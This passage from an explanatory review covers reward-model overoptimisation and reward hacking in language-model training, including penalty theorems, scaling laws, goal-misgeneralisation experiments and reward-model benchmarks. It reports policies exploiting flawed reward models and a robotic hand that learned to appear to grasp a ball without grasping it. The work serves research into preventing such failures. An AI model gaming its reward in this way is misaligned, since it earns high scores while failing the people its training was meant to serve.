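$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action in it. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. If the policy had to move further for the same proxy gain, so that $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8, or −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

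The theorem suggests what to maximise instead of the proxy alone:

$$\text{average proxy reward} - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. A perfect correlation needs no penalty. A correlation of 0.8 gives a $\lambda$ of 0.6$\sigma$, and a correlation of 0.4 gives 0.92$\sigma$. If a policy does better than the base policy on this objective, its true reward must have risen, though the theorem doesn't promise that any such policy exists. Like the training error, $r$ depends on the true reward, so the designer has to guess it.

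### What a penalty should measure

The KL penalty that most chatbot developers use is based on the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, whereas $\chi^2$ is based on the ratio itself. The two differ greatly for responses that are rare in the training data. When the tenancy chatbot makes promises 80% of the time, its KL divergence from the training data is 3.2 and its $\chi^2$ divergence is 63. If promises had been a hundred times rarer in training, the KL divergence would be 6.9 and the $\chi^2$ divergence about 6,400. The KL penalty therefore only about doubles when the training data contain a hundredth of the evidence about the answers the chatbot moves to.

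Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that a penalty should compare policies' outcomes as well as their actions at each step. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but over time the patients' glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Comparing actions and comparing outcomes are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they can differ once it holds long conversations or uses tools.

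The experiments trained policies with several penalties and measured the true reward, where higher is better. In the pandemic simulation, the policy set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out their political cost. In the chatbot experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

| What the policy optimised | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
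|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a penalty, the traffic policy did about 25 times worse than the simulated human driving it started from. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, policies achieved roughly 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The best pandemic policy may have been far from the base policy, and a penalty on distance discourages beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. The advantage of $\chi^2$ over KL was also small for the chatbot, and in the pandemic simulation a KL penalty on situations did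 better than either penalty in the table. The researchers chose the best penalty strength for these results by looking at the true reward, which a developer who needed the method couldn't do.

In principle, the error can be arbitrarily large even when a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's responses has a learned score that is 10,000 too high. A policy that writes that response once in every thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average learned score by about 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.006, with no benefit to users. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, some policies earn an arbitrarily high learned score at almost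 no KL divergence while being no better than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about extreme scores in these models, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality, in which case their proof that the penalty works doesn't apply. Capping the score would prevent the unlimited failure, though a capped score can still be badly wrong, as the tenancy example shows.

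Huang and colleagues apply $\chi^2$ regularisation when a system chooses among responses, without further training. They prove that best-of-n sampling eventually gets worse as n grows, and that their method doesn't. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then declined as n increased, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. Accuracy did not decline with their method, because their method did not select for higher scores beyond a threshold that the regularisation set.

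### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

A designer who knows only that a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward could be facing any of a huge number of true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For each policy they calculate which true reward, among all those with the assumed correlation, would make that policy look worst. The resulting guarantee, in the same units as before, is

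$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r \times \text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\text{proxy gain})^2}$$

The new term doesn't penalise the policy for movement that the proxy gain accounts for. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8 at a $\chi^2$ of 1, but hardly changes at a $\chi^2$ of 4, going from −0.25 to −0.24. The two guarantees become positive at exactly the same point, so switching to the new one doesn't allow any policy that the old one would have ruled out. It does give a better estimate of how much a policy might gain or lose, and training against it produces different policies.

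In the traffic, pandemic, glucose and chatbot environments, these policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their average true reward was competitive. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. It did best when the worst case used the same features as the proxy, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included features it hadn't seen in training. The general version lost little in that test. A designer who assumes the wrong features can therefore end up with a less robust policy than one who uses the general version.

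To estimate how far a policy has moved from the base policy, both methods train a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method trained this classifier too little, and its policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Longer training greatly reduced these visits. In such situations, the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward can be. The published worst-case returns leave these visits out, and Liu and colleagues report separately how often they happened.

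Choosing the correlation remains a problem. The team tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. This method doesn't require the true reward, but the value it selects isn't necessarily the real correlation. If the real correlation is lower, the true reward lies outside the set of rewards the policy was trained to handle, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

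### Measured curves

The theorems give limits, but experiments can show what usually happens. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, because human labels were too expensive for the thousands of measurements they needed. They used the gold model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

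The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-n sampling and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and this $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-n score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. It returns to its starting level at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then found that it still held for samples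 of up to 60,000. They attribute the decline to optimisation moving responses outside the proxy's training data, as in the tenancy example.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so their gold scores fell less under optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It ended the run at a smaller distance, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

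Later work has found the same rise and fall with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the result supports the shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *RePO* (2025) fitted the formula well to another such method after replacing the KL distance with the average margin between preferred and rejected responses. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

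Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Developers waste data if they allow too little divergence and risk overoptimising if they allow too much. With ten times as many comparisons, they can justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from about ten times as many responses. Gains also grow very slowly with data. Taken literally, and ignoring constants, the rule implies that doubling the gain supported by 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

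Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the peak gold score on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. With clean labels, the rule explained at least 97% of the variation in the peak. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95%. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and with the smallest proxy the two fits were statistically indistinguishable. The experiment is therefore better evidence that gains come slowly than that they follow this exact rule.

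It's surprising that the rule fits at all, because the theory behind it treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw. Under that assumption, learning that one polite answer is good provides no information about other polite answers, and the system can choose better than chance only among responses that appeared in a comparison. Real reward models do generalise between similar responses. Either this generalisation helps less than expected under strong optimisation, or it changes the constants in the rule but growth remains slow. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

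### Collecting new comparisons along the way

If the error arises because the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. By that prediction, going from one round to two adds 0.69$\beta d$, but from three to four adds only 0.29$\beta d$.

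In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model each time kept positive gold scores even at large KL divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds and a little overoptimisation remained.

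Keeping all earlier comparisons worked better than using only the newest ones. Policies that restarted from the original model each round did best, while those that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from bad behaviour they had already learned. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round carries on from the last, so the experiment supports the idea of diminishing returns but does not test the formula itself.

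All of these experiments measure error against a gold model, which is not the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit their gold model too, given enough optimisation, so they didn't train a chatbot directly on it. Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. New comparisons from the same people would not have corrected this.

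## What do models learn from preference data, and does it carry over to new data?

Optimisation exploits errors that a reward model already contains, and many of these errors come from coincidences in its training data. Suppose you always choose doctors who take time to explain your options, and they all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that watched you might learn that you want a say in your treatment, or it might learn that you like family medicine. You would notice the difference when you needed a cardiologist. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this to introduce a test of whether language models learn the underlying value or the feature that happened to accompany it.

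### Separating a value from a surface feature

Each question in the test begins with a made-up user's record of choices between AI tools. In one record, the user always prefers a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects its past errors and never adapts. The researchers then swap the surface feature, adaptability, so that the new choice is between a tool that avoids harm but never adapts and one that corrects errors and adapts. A language model reads the record and predicts which tool the user will pick. The model has followed the value if it names the tool that avoids harm, and the surface feature if it names the one that adapts.

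Six of the eleven values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and justice. The other five, including security and tradition, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate surface features, for example formal or informal address, and kept 20 contrasts that crowdworkers rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable. They set the choices in eight fields, such as healthcare and finance, and sampled 400 combinations of values, features and field. For each combination, they asked ten questions after a record of 5 choices, ten after 20 and ten after 40, for a total of 12,000.

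Three experiments tested the materials on people. Crowdworkers rated the values and the candidate surface features on a scale from −2 for a deep value to +2 for a shallow preference. The values averaged −0.98 and the features 0.34. Other participants learned which of two values a user cared about more, and predicted that the user would pick the matching tool in 91% of 200 trials. In the last experiment, participants learned which value and feature each option was meant to express, and matched them correctly in 98% of 210 trials. The options therefore express the intended values, and people find it natural for such values to guide a choice. But none of these experiments gave people the models' task of working out the value from the record alone, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

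On the test, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value in 30% of cases on average, and all nine scored below the 50% that guessing would give.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to reason first | Told to follow the deeper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
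| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| All nine | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the larger model did better in two of the five comparisons within a family. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their explanations. The value mattered more than the field. Models followed tradition in 51% of cases and universalism, here meaning concern for everyone's welfare, in 42%. They followed honesty and self-improvement least often. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may score differently.

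### Did the questions have a right answer?

One objection is that the records don't contain enough information to determine which answer is right, because they were designed so that every choice fits both accounts of the user. Suppose a model initially assigns a 70% probability to the user choosing tools by style and 30% to the user choosing by principle. Both accounts predict every choice in the record, so the probabilities are the same after forty choices. The results are consistent with this, since the models followed the value 31% of the time after the shortest records and 30% after the longer ones. On this view, the benchmark measures models' prior assumptions about people.

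The objection is stronger because the question asks what the user would be more likely to choose, and people do sometimes choose by style. A model that names the adaptable tool could be predicting the proxy correctly and still be a poor guide to what the user cares about. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict that the user will choose by value, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

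The objection applies less to the last column of the table. Once the prompt includes an instruction to go by the deeper value, there is a right answer, and the models gave it only 33% of the time. A model that understood the instruction but couldn't identify the value would have scored about 50% by guessing, so these models were still following the surface feature. They did well on the checks designed for people, where the prompt named the values involved. They therefore seem able to recognise a named value but not to infer one from a pattern of choices, as an assistant learning from a user's history would have to.

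The test is also a worst case. Outside the test, a surface feature rarely accompanies a value every time, and each exception is evidence about whether the person cares about the feature or the value.

### Examples in a prompt and training on comparisons

The models in the benchmark learned only from examples in their prompts, which don't change a model's weights. An assistant might use a customer's past orders in a similar way. A reward model instead learns by adjusting its weights to fit thousands of comparisons. It could come to rely on different features, so the 30% figure may not apply to reward models.

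It doesn't even hold for all prompts. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) describes similar experiments in which two features of a text predicted its label equally well. GPT-3 models strongly favoured sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. The results may differ because hardly anyone would label a text by its punctuation, but somebody might well choose an assistant for its formality. Instructions often changed which feature the models used, but were less effective against a strong initial bias, much as in the Deep Value Benchmark.

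*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), a systematic study, provides separate evidence that trained reward models make this kind of mistake. Learned rewards got worse when the data included irrelevant features, when the stated preferences were noisy, and when the model could see only part of the situation. Policies trained on these rewards moved into situations unlike the training data, where they earned high learned rewards but low true ones.

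A comparison doesn't record why someone preferred an option, but developers could ask. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason to the comparisons, such as "avoids collisions". Their method represents the reason as a direction in the model's internal space and trains the model to score behaviour mainly by the features along that direction. When the irrelevant features changed, these reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. Policies trained for new tasks did up to twice as well. These results support Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' complaint about comparison labels, but a stated reason is another proxy, and people may misreport why they chose something.

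Ties can supply similar information without raters having to give reasons. If raters judge two answers equally good and one is three times as long, training the model to score them equally teaches it that length doesn't matter. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes choosing the ties that most reduce a model's reliance on features like length, since developers can train on only a limited number.

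### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers met the same ambiguity earlier in game-playing agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the original version of the coin experiment that Armstrong and colleagues later tried to solve. The agents learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This differs from a more ordinary failure, such as falling into a pit, where the agent's skills themselves fail.

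The agents in these experiments earned points only for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct and the mistake was in what the policy learned from it. With a learned reward model, the same confusion can therefore occur twice, once when the reward model learns from people and again when the policy learns from the reward model. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects the two, describing reward confusion as a reliance on misleading correlations that arises while a system is learning a reward.

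When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at finding it wherever it was. This is encouraging for reward models, because real preference data usually contain a few similar exceptions, such as polite answers that are wrong and blunt ones that are right.

The results of a maze experiment were less encouraging. Agents trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner still went there when researchers moved the cheese. When the cheese was instead placed at random within a region around the corner during training, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner brought them close to the cheese. A model can therefore learn an imperfect proxy, so the perfect correlations in the Deep Value Benchmark's training data aren't enough reason to dismiss it.

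In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to favour either colour or shape. Langosco and colleagues accept that this counts as a failure only if the designer wanted lines, which is the same difficulty the benchmark raises.

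In the last game, agents needed a key to open a chest and earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests. They had learned to treat an instrumental value as a final one. De Font-Reaulx warns of the same mistake in an assistant that keeps booking flu shots.

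Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough for an agent to acquire real skills, and a proxy that matches the goal in training but departs from it later. Langosco and colleagues think that almost any realistic task meets both conditions, and that what an agent learns then depends mostly on which goal is easier for it to learn. A proxy may be easier because its features are simpler or because it brings reward more often. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that when training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The result doesn't establish how often this will happen.

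### From one preference dataset to another

In games, researchers can separate the goal from the proxy exactly. They can't do this with real preference data, but they can train a reward model on one dataset and test it on another that is supposed to measure the same thing. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness.

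The researchers were studying weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. This simulates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The small "teacher", with 1 to 2 billion parameters, learned from the original labels on half of a dataset. It then labelled the other half, and a "student" with 8 billion parameters learned from those labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained the large model on the original labels. They tested all the models on new datasets without first adjusting the models to them.

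Their results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, include each model's accuracy on that dataset and two others. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, so guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, original labels | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
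| Student, teacher's labels | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Student, SEAM method | 58.36 | 62.91 | 70.14 |
| Student, anchored | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Large model, original labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

Le and colleagues use three measures. The raw gain is how far the student beats its teacher on the original dataset, which for the ordinary student is 1.71 points (75.74 − 74.03). The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a new dataset, which for the ordinary student is 1.46 points on Anthropic Helpful. The net transfer score is the gain on the new dataset minus any loss on the original one. In SEAM, an earlier method, the large model writes out reasons based on principles and the small model chooses the final label. SEAM gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on the original dataset, HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score was −5.72.

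The ordinary student does reasonably well on HelpSteer3 but only a little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. The change of dataset explains more of this than the weak labels do. The large model trained on the original labels scored only 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 72.64% for the same kind of model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Across all pairs of datasets, changing the dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.22 points even with the original labels. Using a weak teacher's labels lowered ordinary students' scores by another 1.15 points.

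That average combines a drop in accuracy of about 8.4 points for helpfulness with one of about 2.0 points for harmlessness, calculated from Le and colleagues' published accuracies. On one harmlessness dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, large models trained on a different harmlessness dataset, RAIL, even did better than those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, scoring 95 to 96% rather than 88 to 89%. Perhaps harmlessness transfers better because people agree more about which of two answers is dangerous than about which is more useful.

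A drop in accuracy between datasets can have causes other than extrapolation error, because the datasets differ in both their conversations and their judges. Prompts average 565 tokens (the word-like pieces into which models divide text) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred answers average 389 and 56. Several people graded each pair in HelpSteer3, people made simple choices in Anthropic Helpful, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. A model may therefore fail on a new dataset because the answers are unfamiliar, or because the raters have a different idea of helpfulness from the one it correctly learned. Le and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate these causes. More varied training data would help with unfamiliar answers, but if the raters disagree, someone has to decide whose idea of helpfulness the model should follow.

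### Staying close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset replaces broadly useful features in the student with features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, which they call anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before this training. For each answer, it measures how far the student's internal representation has moved from the copy's, and adds a penalty for the distance:

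$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the teacher's labels} + \lambda \times \text{average squared distance from the frozen copy}$$

Like anchoring, the KL penalty in chatbot training discourages drift from a starting point, but it applies to a policy's responses rather than the inside of the reward model. Of the three anchoring strengths $\lambda$ tested, the smallest, 0.0001, worked best, and stronger anchoring stopped the student from learning the task.

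On HelpSteer3 the anchored student beat the ordinary one everywhere, and on Anthropic Helpful it narrowly beat the large model trained on the original labels. Over all datasets and both model families, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. With anchoring, weak labels lowered performance on new datasets by an average of 0.23 points instead of 1.15. However, many of the 60 comparisons count the same success twice, because the net transfer score equals the out-of-distribution gain whenever a student at least matches its teacher on the original dataset, and anchored students always did.

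Simpler ways of limiting the training, such as stopping early, helped less than anchoring overall. A penalty on changes to the model's weights gained 9.03 points on UltraFeedback, compared with 7.93 for anchoring, but it did only about half as well as anchoring on Anthropic Helpful. In a small test of practical use, reward models trained on HelpSteer3 had to pick the best of four UltraFeedback answers. The anchored model was right 48.9% of the time and the ordinary student 45.2%, while an anchored model trained on UltraFeedback reached 55.5%.

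Anchoring failed for one pair of datasets. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.82% on Anthropic Helpful, below its own small teacher's 59.43%, and changing the strength or location of the penalty didn't fix this. The large Qwen model trained on the original labels also scored below the small teacher, at 58.40%. Weak labels and too much drift therefore don't fully explain the failure. Anchoring doesn't address most of the remaining gap between datasets.

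### Supervisors judging unfamiliar cases

In Le and colleagues' experiments, the teacher labels the kind of data it was trained on, and the data changes afterwards. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), the data changes before the labelling. A small supervisor learns from one kind of data and then labels another kind, on which the student is trained and tested. This resembles asking raters who know about recipes to judge answers about eviction.

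In an image-recognition experiment, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs degraded in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the stronger student trained on those labels was less accurate than the supervisor.

The results for human preferences were milder. A small supervisor model trained on helpfulness comparisons labelled harmlessness comparisons, and a larger student model was trained on those labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, the supervisor had a win rate of 59.82% and the student 61.38%. The same large model trained on the original labels reached 66.98%, so the student recovered 1.56 of a possible 7.16 points, or 22%. With a supervisor trained on harmlessness comparisons, the student recovered 23%, but that setup had only a third as many examples, so we can't tell how much the unfamiliar subject reduced the recovery.

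Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student model first trains on the examples on which they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as training continues. This raised the win rate to 64.04%, achieving 59% of the possible gain. In the image experiments, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no access to the correct labels.

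The method works because the supervisors make different mistakes. In the main experiments, the supervisors differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety of human raters. This setup also doesn't capture the mistakes that raters share, and a student that starts with the cases raters agree on will learn those mistakes first.

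### What a benchmark score predicts

Most developers choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. One such benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Five areas cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In these, a reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. A sixth area tests ties, where several answers are correct. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, the model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

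Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark scores predict anything useful by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. The scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. A reward model's benchmark score is therefore a good guide to how well it will work for best-of-n sampling, at least on this kind of task. Most of the tasks were in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions, where a program or an answer key can check the result. The correlation is much weaker evidence about qualities that can't be checked this way.

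The results were different for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same language model with each of 17 of the reward models, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model started with an average of 54.1 on a set of nine tests. When the reward model shared its origins and training prompts with the language model, that average rose to around 60, and it made little difference whether the reward model had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. Only the lowest benchmark scores helped to predict a poor result.

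When a reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, or was trained on a different range of prompts, the results dropped sharply. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning, and advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own starting model.

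Part of the explanation may be how far each method moves responses away from those of the original model. Choosing the best of 16 produces a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, and the original model still writes every candidate. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, so that it produces responses that no fixed benchmark contains. This wouldn't explain why a shared origin matters so much, and the experiments don't identify the cause.

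Personal preferences are harder to predict than general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those wishes and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best reward model, but it picked the answer that met the user's wishes at most 75.94% of the time in any of the three subject areas. Larger models were not reliably better.

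Even that figure overstates how well the models predict individual preferences, because in the main test they saw nothing about the user. Ma and colleagues point out that a model can beat 50% without personal information if the user's wishes overlap with what most people want. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, with helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones.

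Ma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's score on their benchmark predicted how well a small language model guided by that reward model would satisfy users. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.26 when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when it was used to train the language model with PPO. NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.92 and 0.93 respectively. Two earlier personalised benchmarks did worse on both measures, and Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will guide a language model.

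That conclusion is too strong, because the rankings contain only six reward models. A random ordering of six models would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper's narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy reflect the number of questions and don't account for the small number of models. The high NDCG scores suggest that the benchmark is good at picking out the best of these six, which would be useful if it held for a larger group.

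When Ma and colleagues added a user's past questions to the prompt, the reward models became less accurate. They then trained a separate model to turn those questions into a short list of what the user probably wanted. When the reward models received that list instead, their accuracy recovered and often rose above what it had been with no personal information.

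## Does broad knowledge of human writing make learned values generalise better?

Le and colleagues' anchoring worked by keeping a reward model close to what it had learned in pretraining, before it was trained on preferences. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people explaining, defending and regretting what they value. If models come to understand human values this way, feedback only has to get them to use that understanding. A few thousand comparisons about recipes might then be enough to train a reward model that also makes good judgements about evictions.

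### Pointing to values that a model already has

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out a version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did. It would also contain their values, but nobody would know where in the simulation to find them. Some concepts seem much easier to find in networks trained to predict. In some of these networks, for example, a single direction in the internal activity corresponds to trees.

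Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The position of each molecule in the bark makes no difference to someone across a field, so a network with limited capacity keeps the summary and drops the rest. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values, but later said that the estimate was about the things people care about, and was less sure about values themselves. This is a large concession, because a model can have clear concepts of health and freedom without representing how much of one a person would give up for the other.

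Wentworth accepts that feedback is always a proxy, but hopes it is a noisy one. A model that already represents human values can use that representation to predict most of the ratings. If the ratings are noisy enough, training may never lead it to model the raters' habits, even though doing so would predict the ratings slightly better.

Suppose a model initially treats "good for the tenant" as a thousand times more probable than "sounds reassuring" as the explanation of its ratings. The two explanations disagree about one comparison in fifty, and raters pick the reassuring answer in three out of four of those cases. Each rating for the reassuring answer divides the odds by three, and each rating for the other answer multiplies them by three. After about 13 such ratings, or some 630 comparisons, an ideal learner would on average have lost its initial preference for the tenant's good. Preference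 datasets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Real training doesn't update odds this neatly, but the example shows why Wentworth warns that the feedback has to be good enough to point to values but too poor to reveal how people produced it, and that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. Wentworth gives this step a 10–20% chance of working, and the whole path about 10%.

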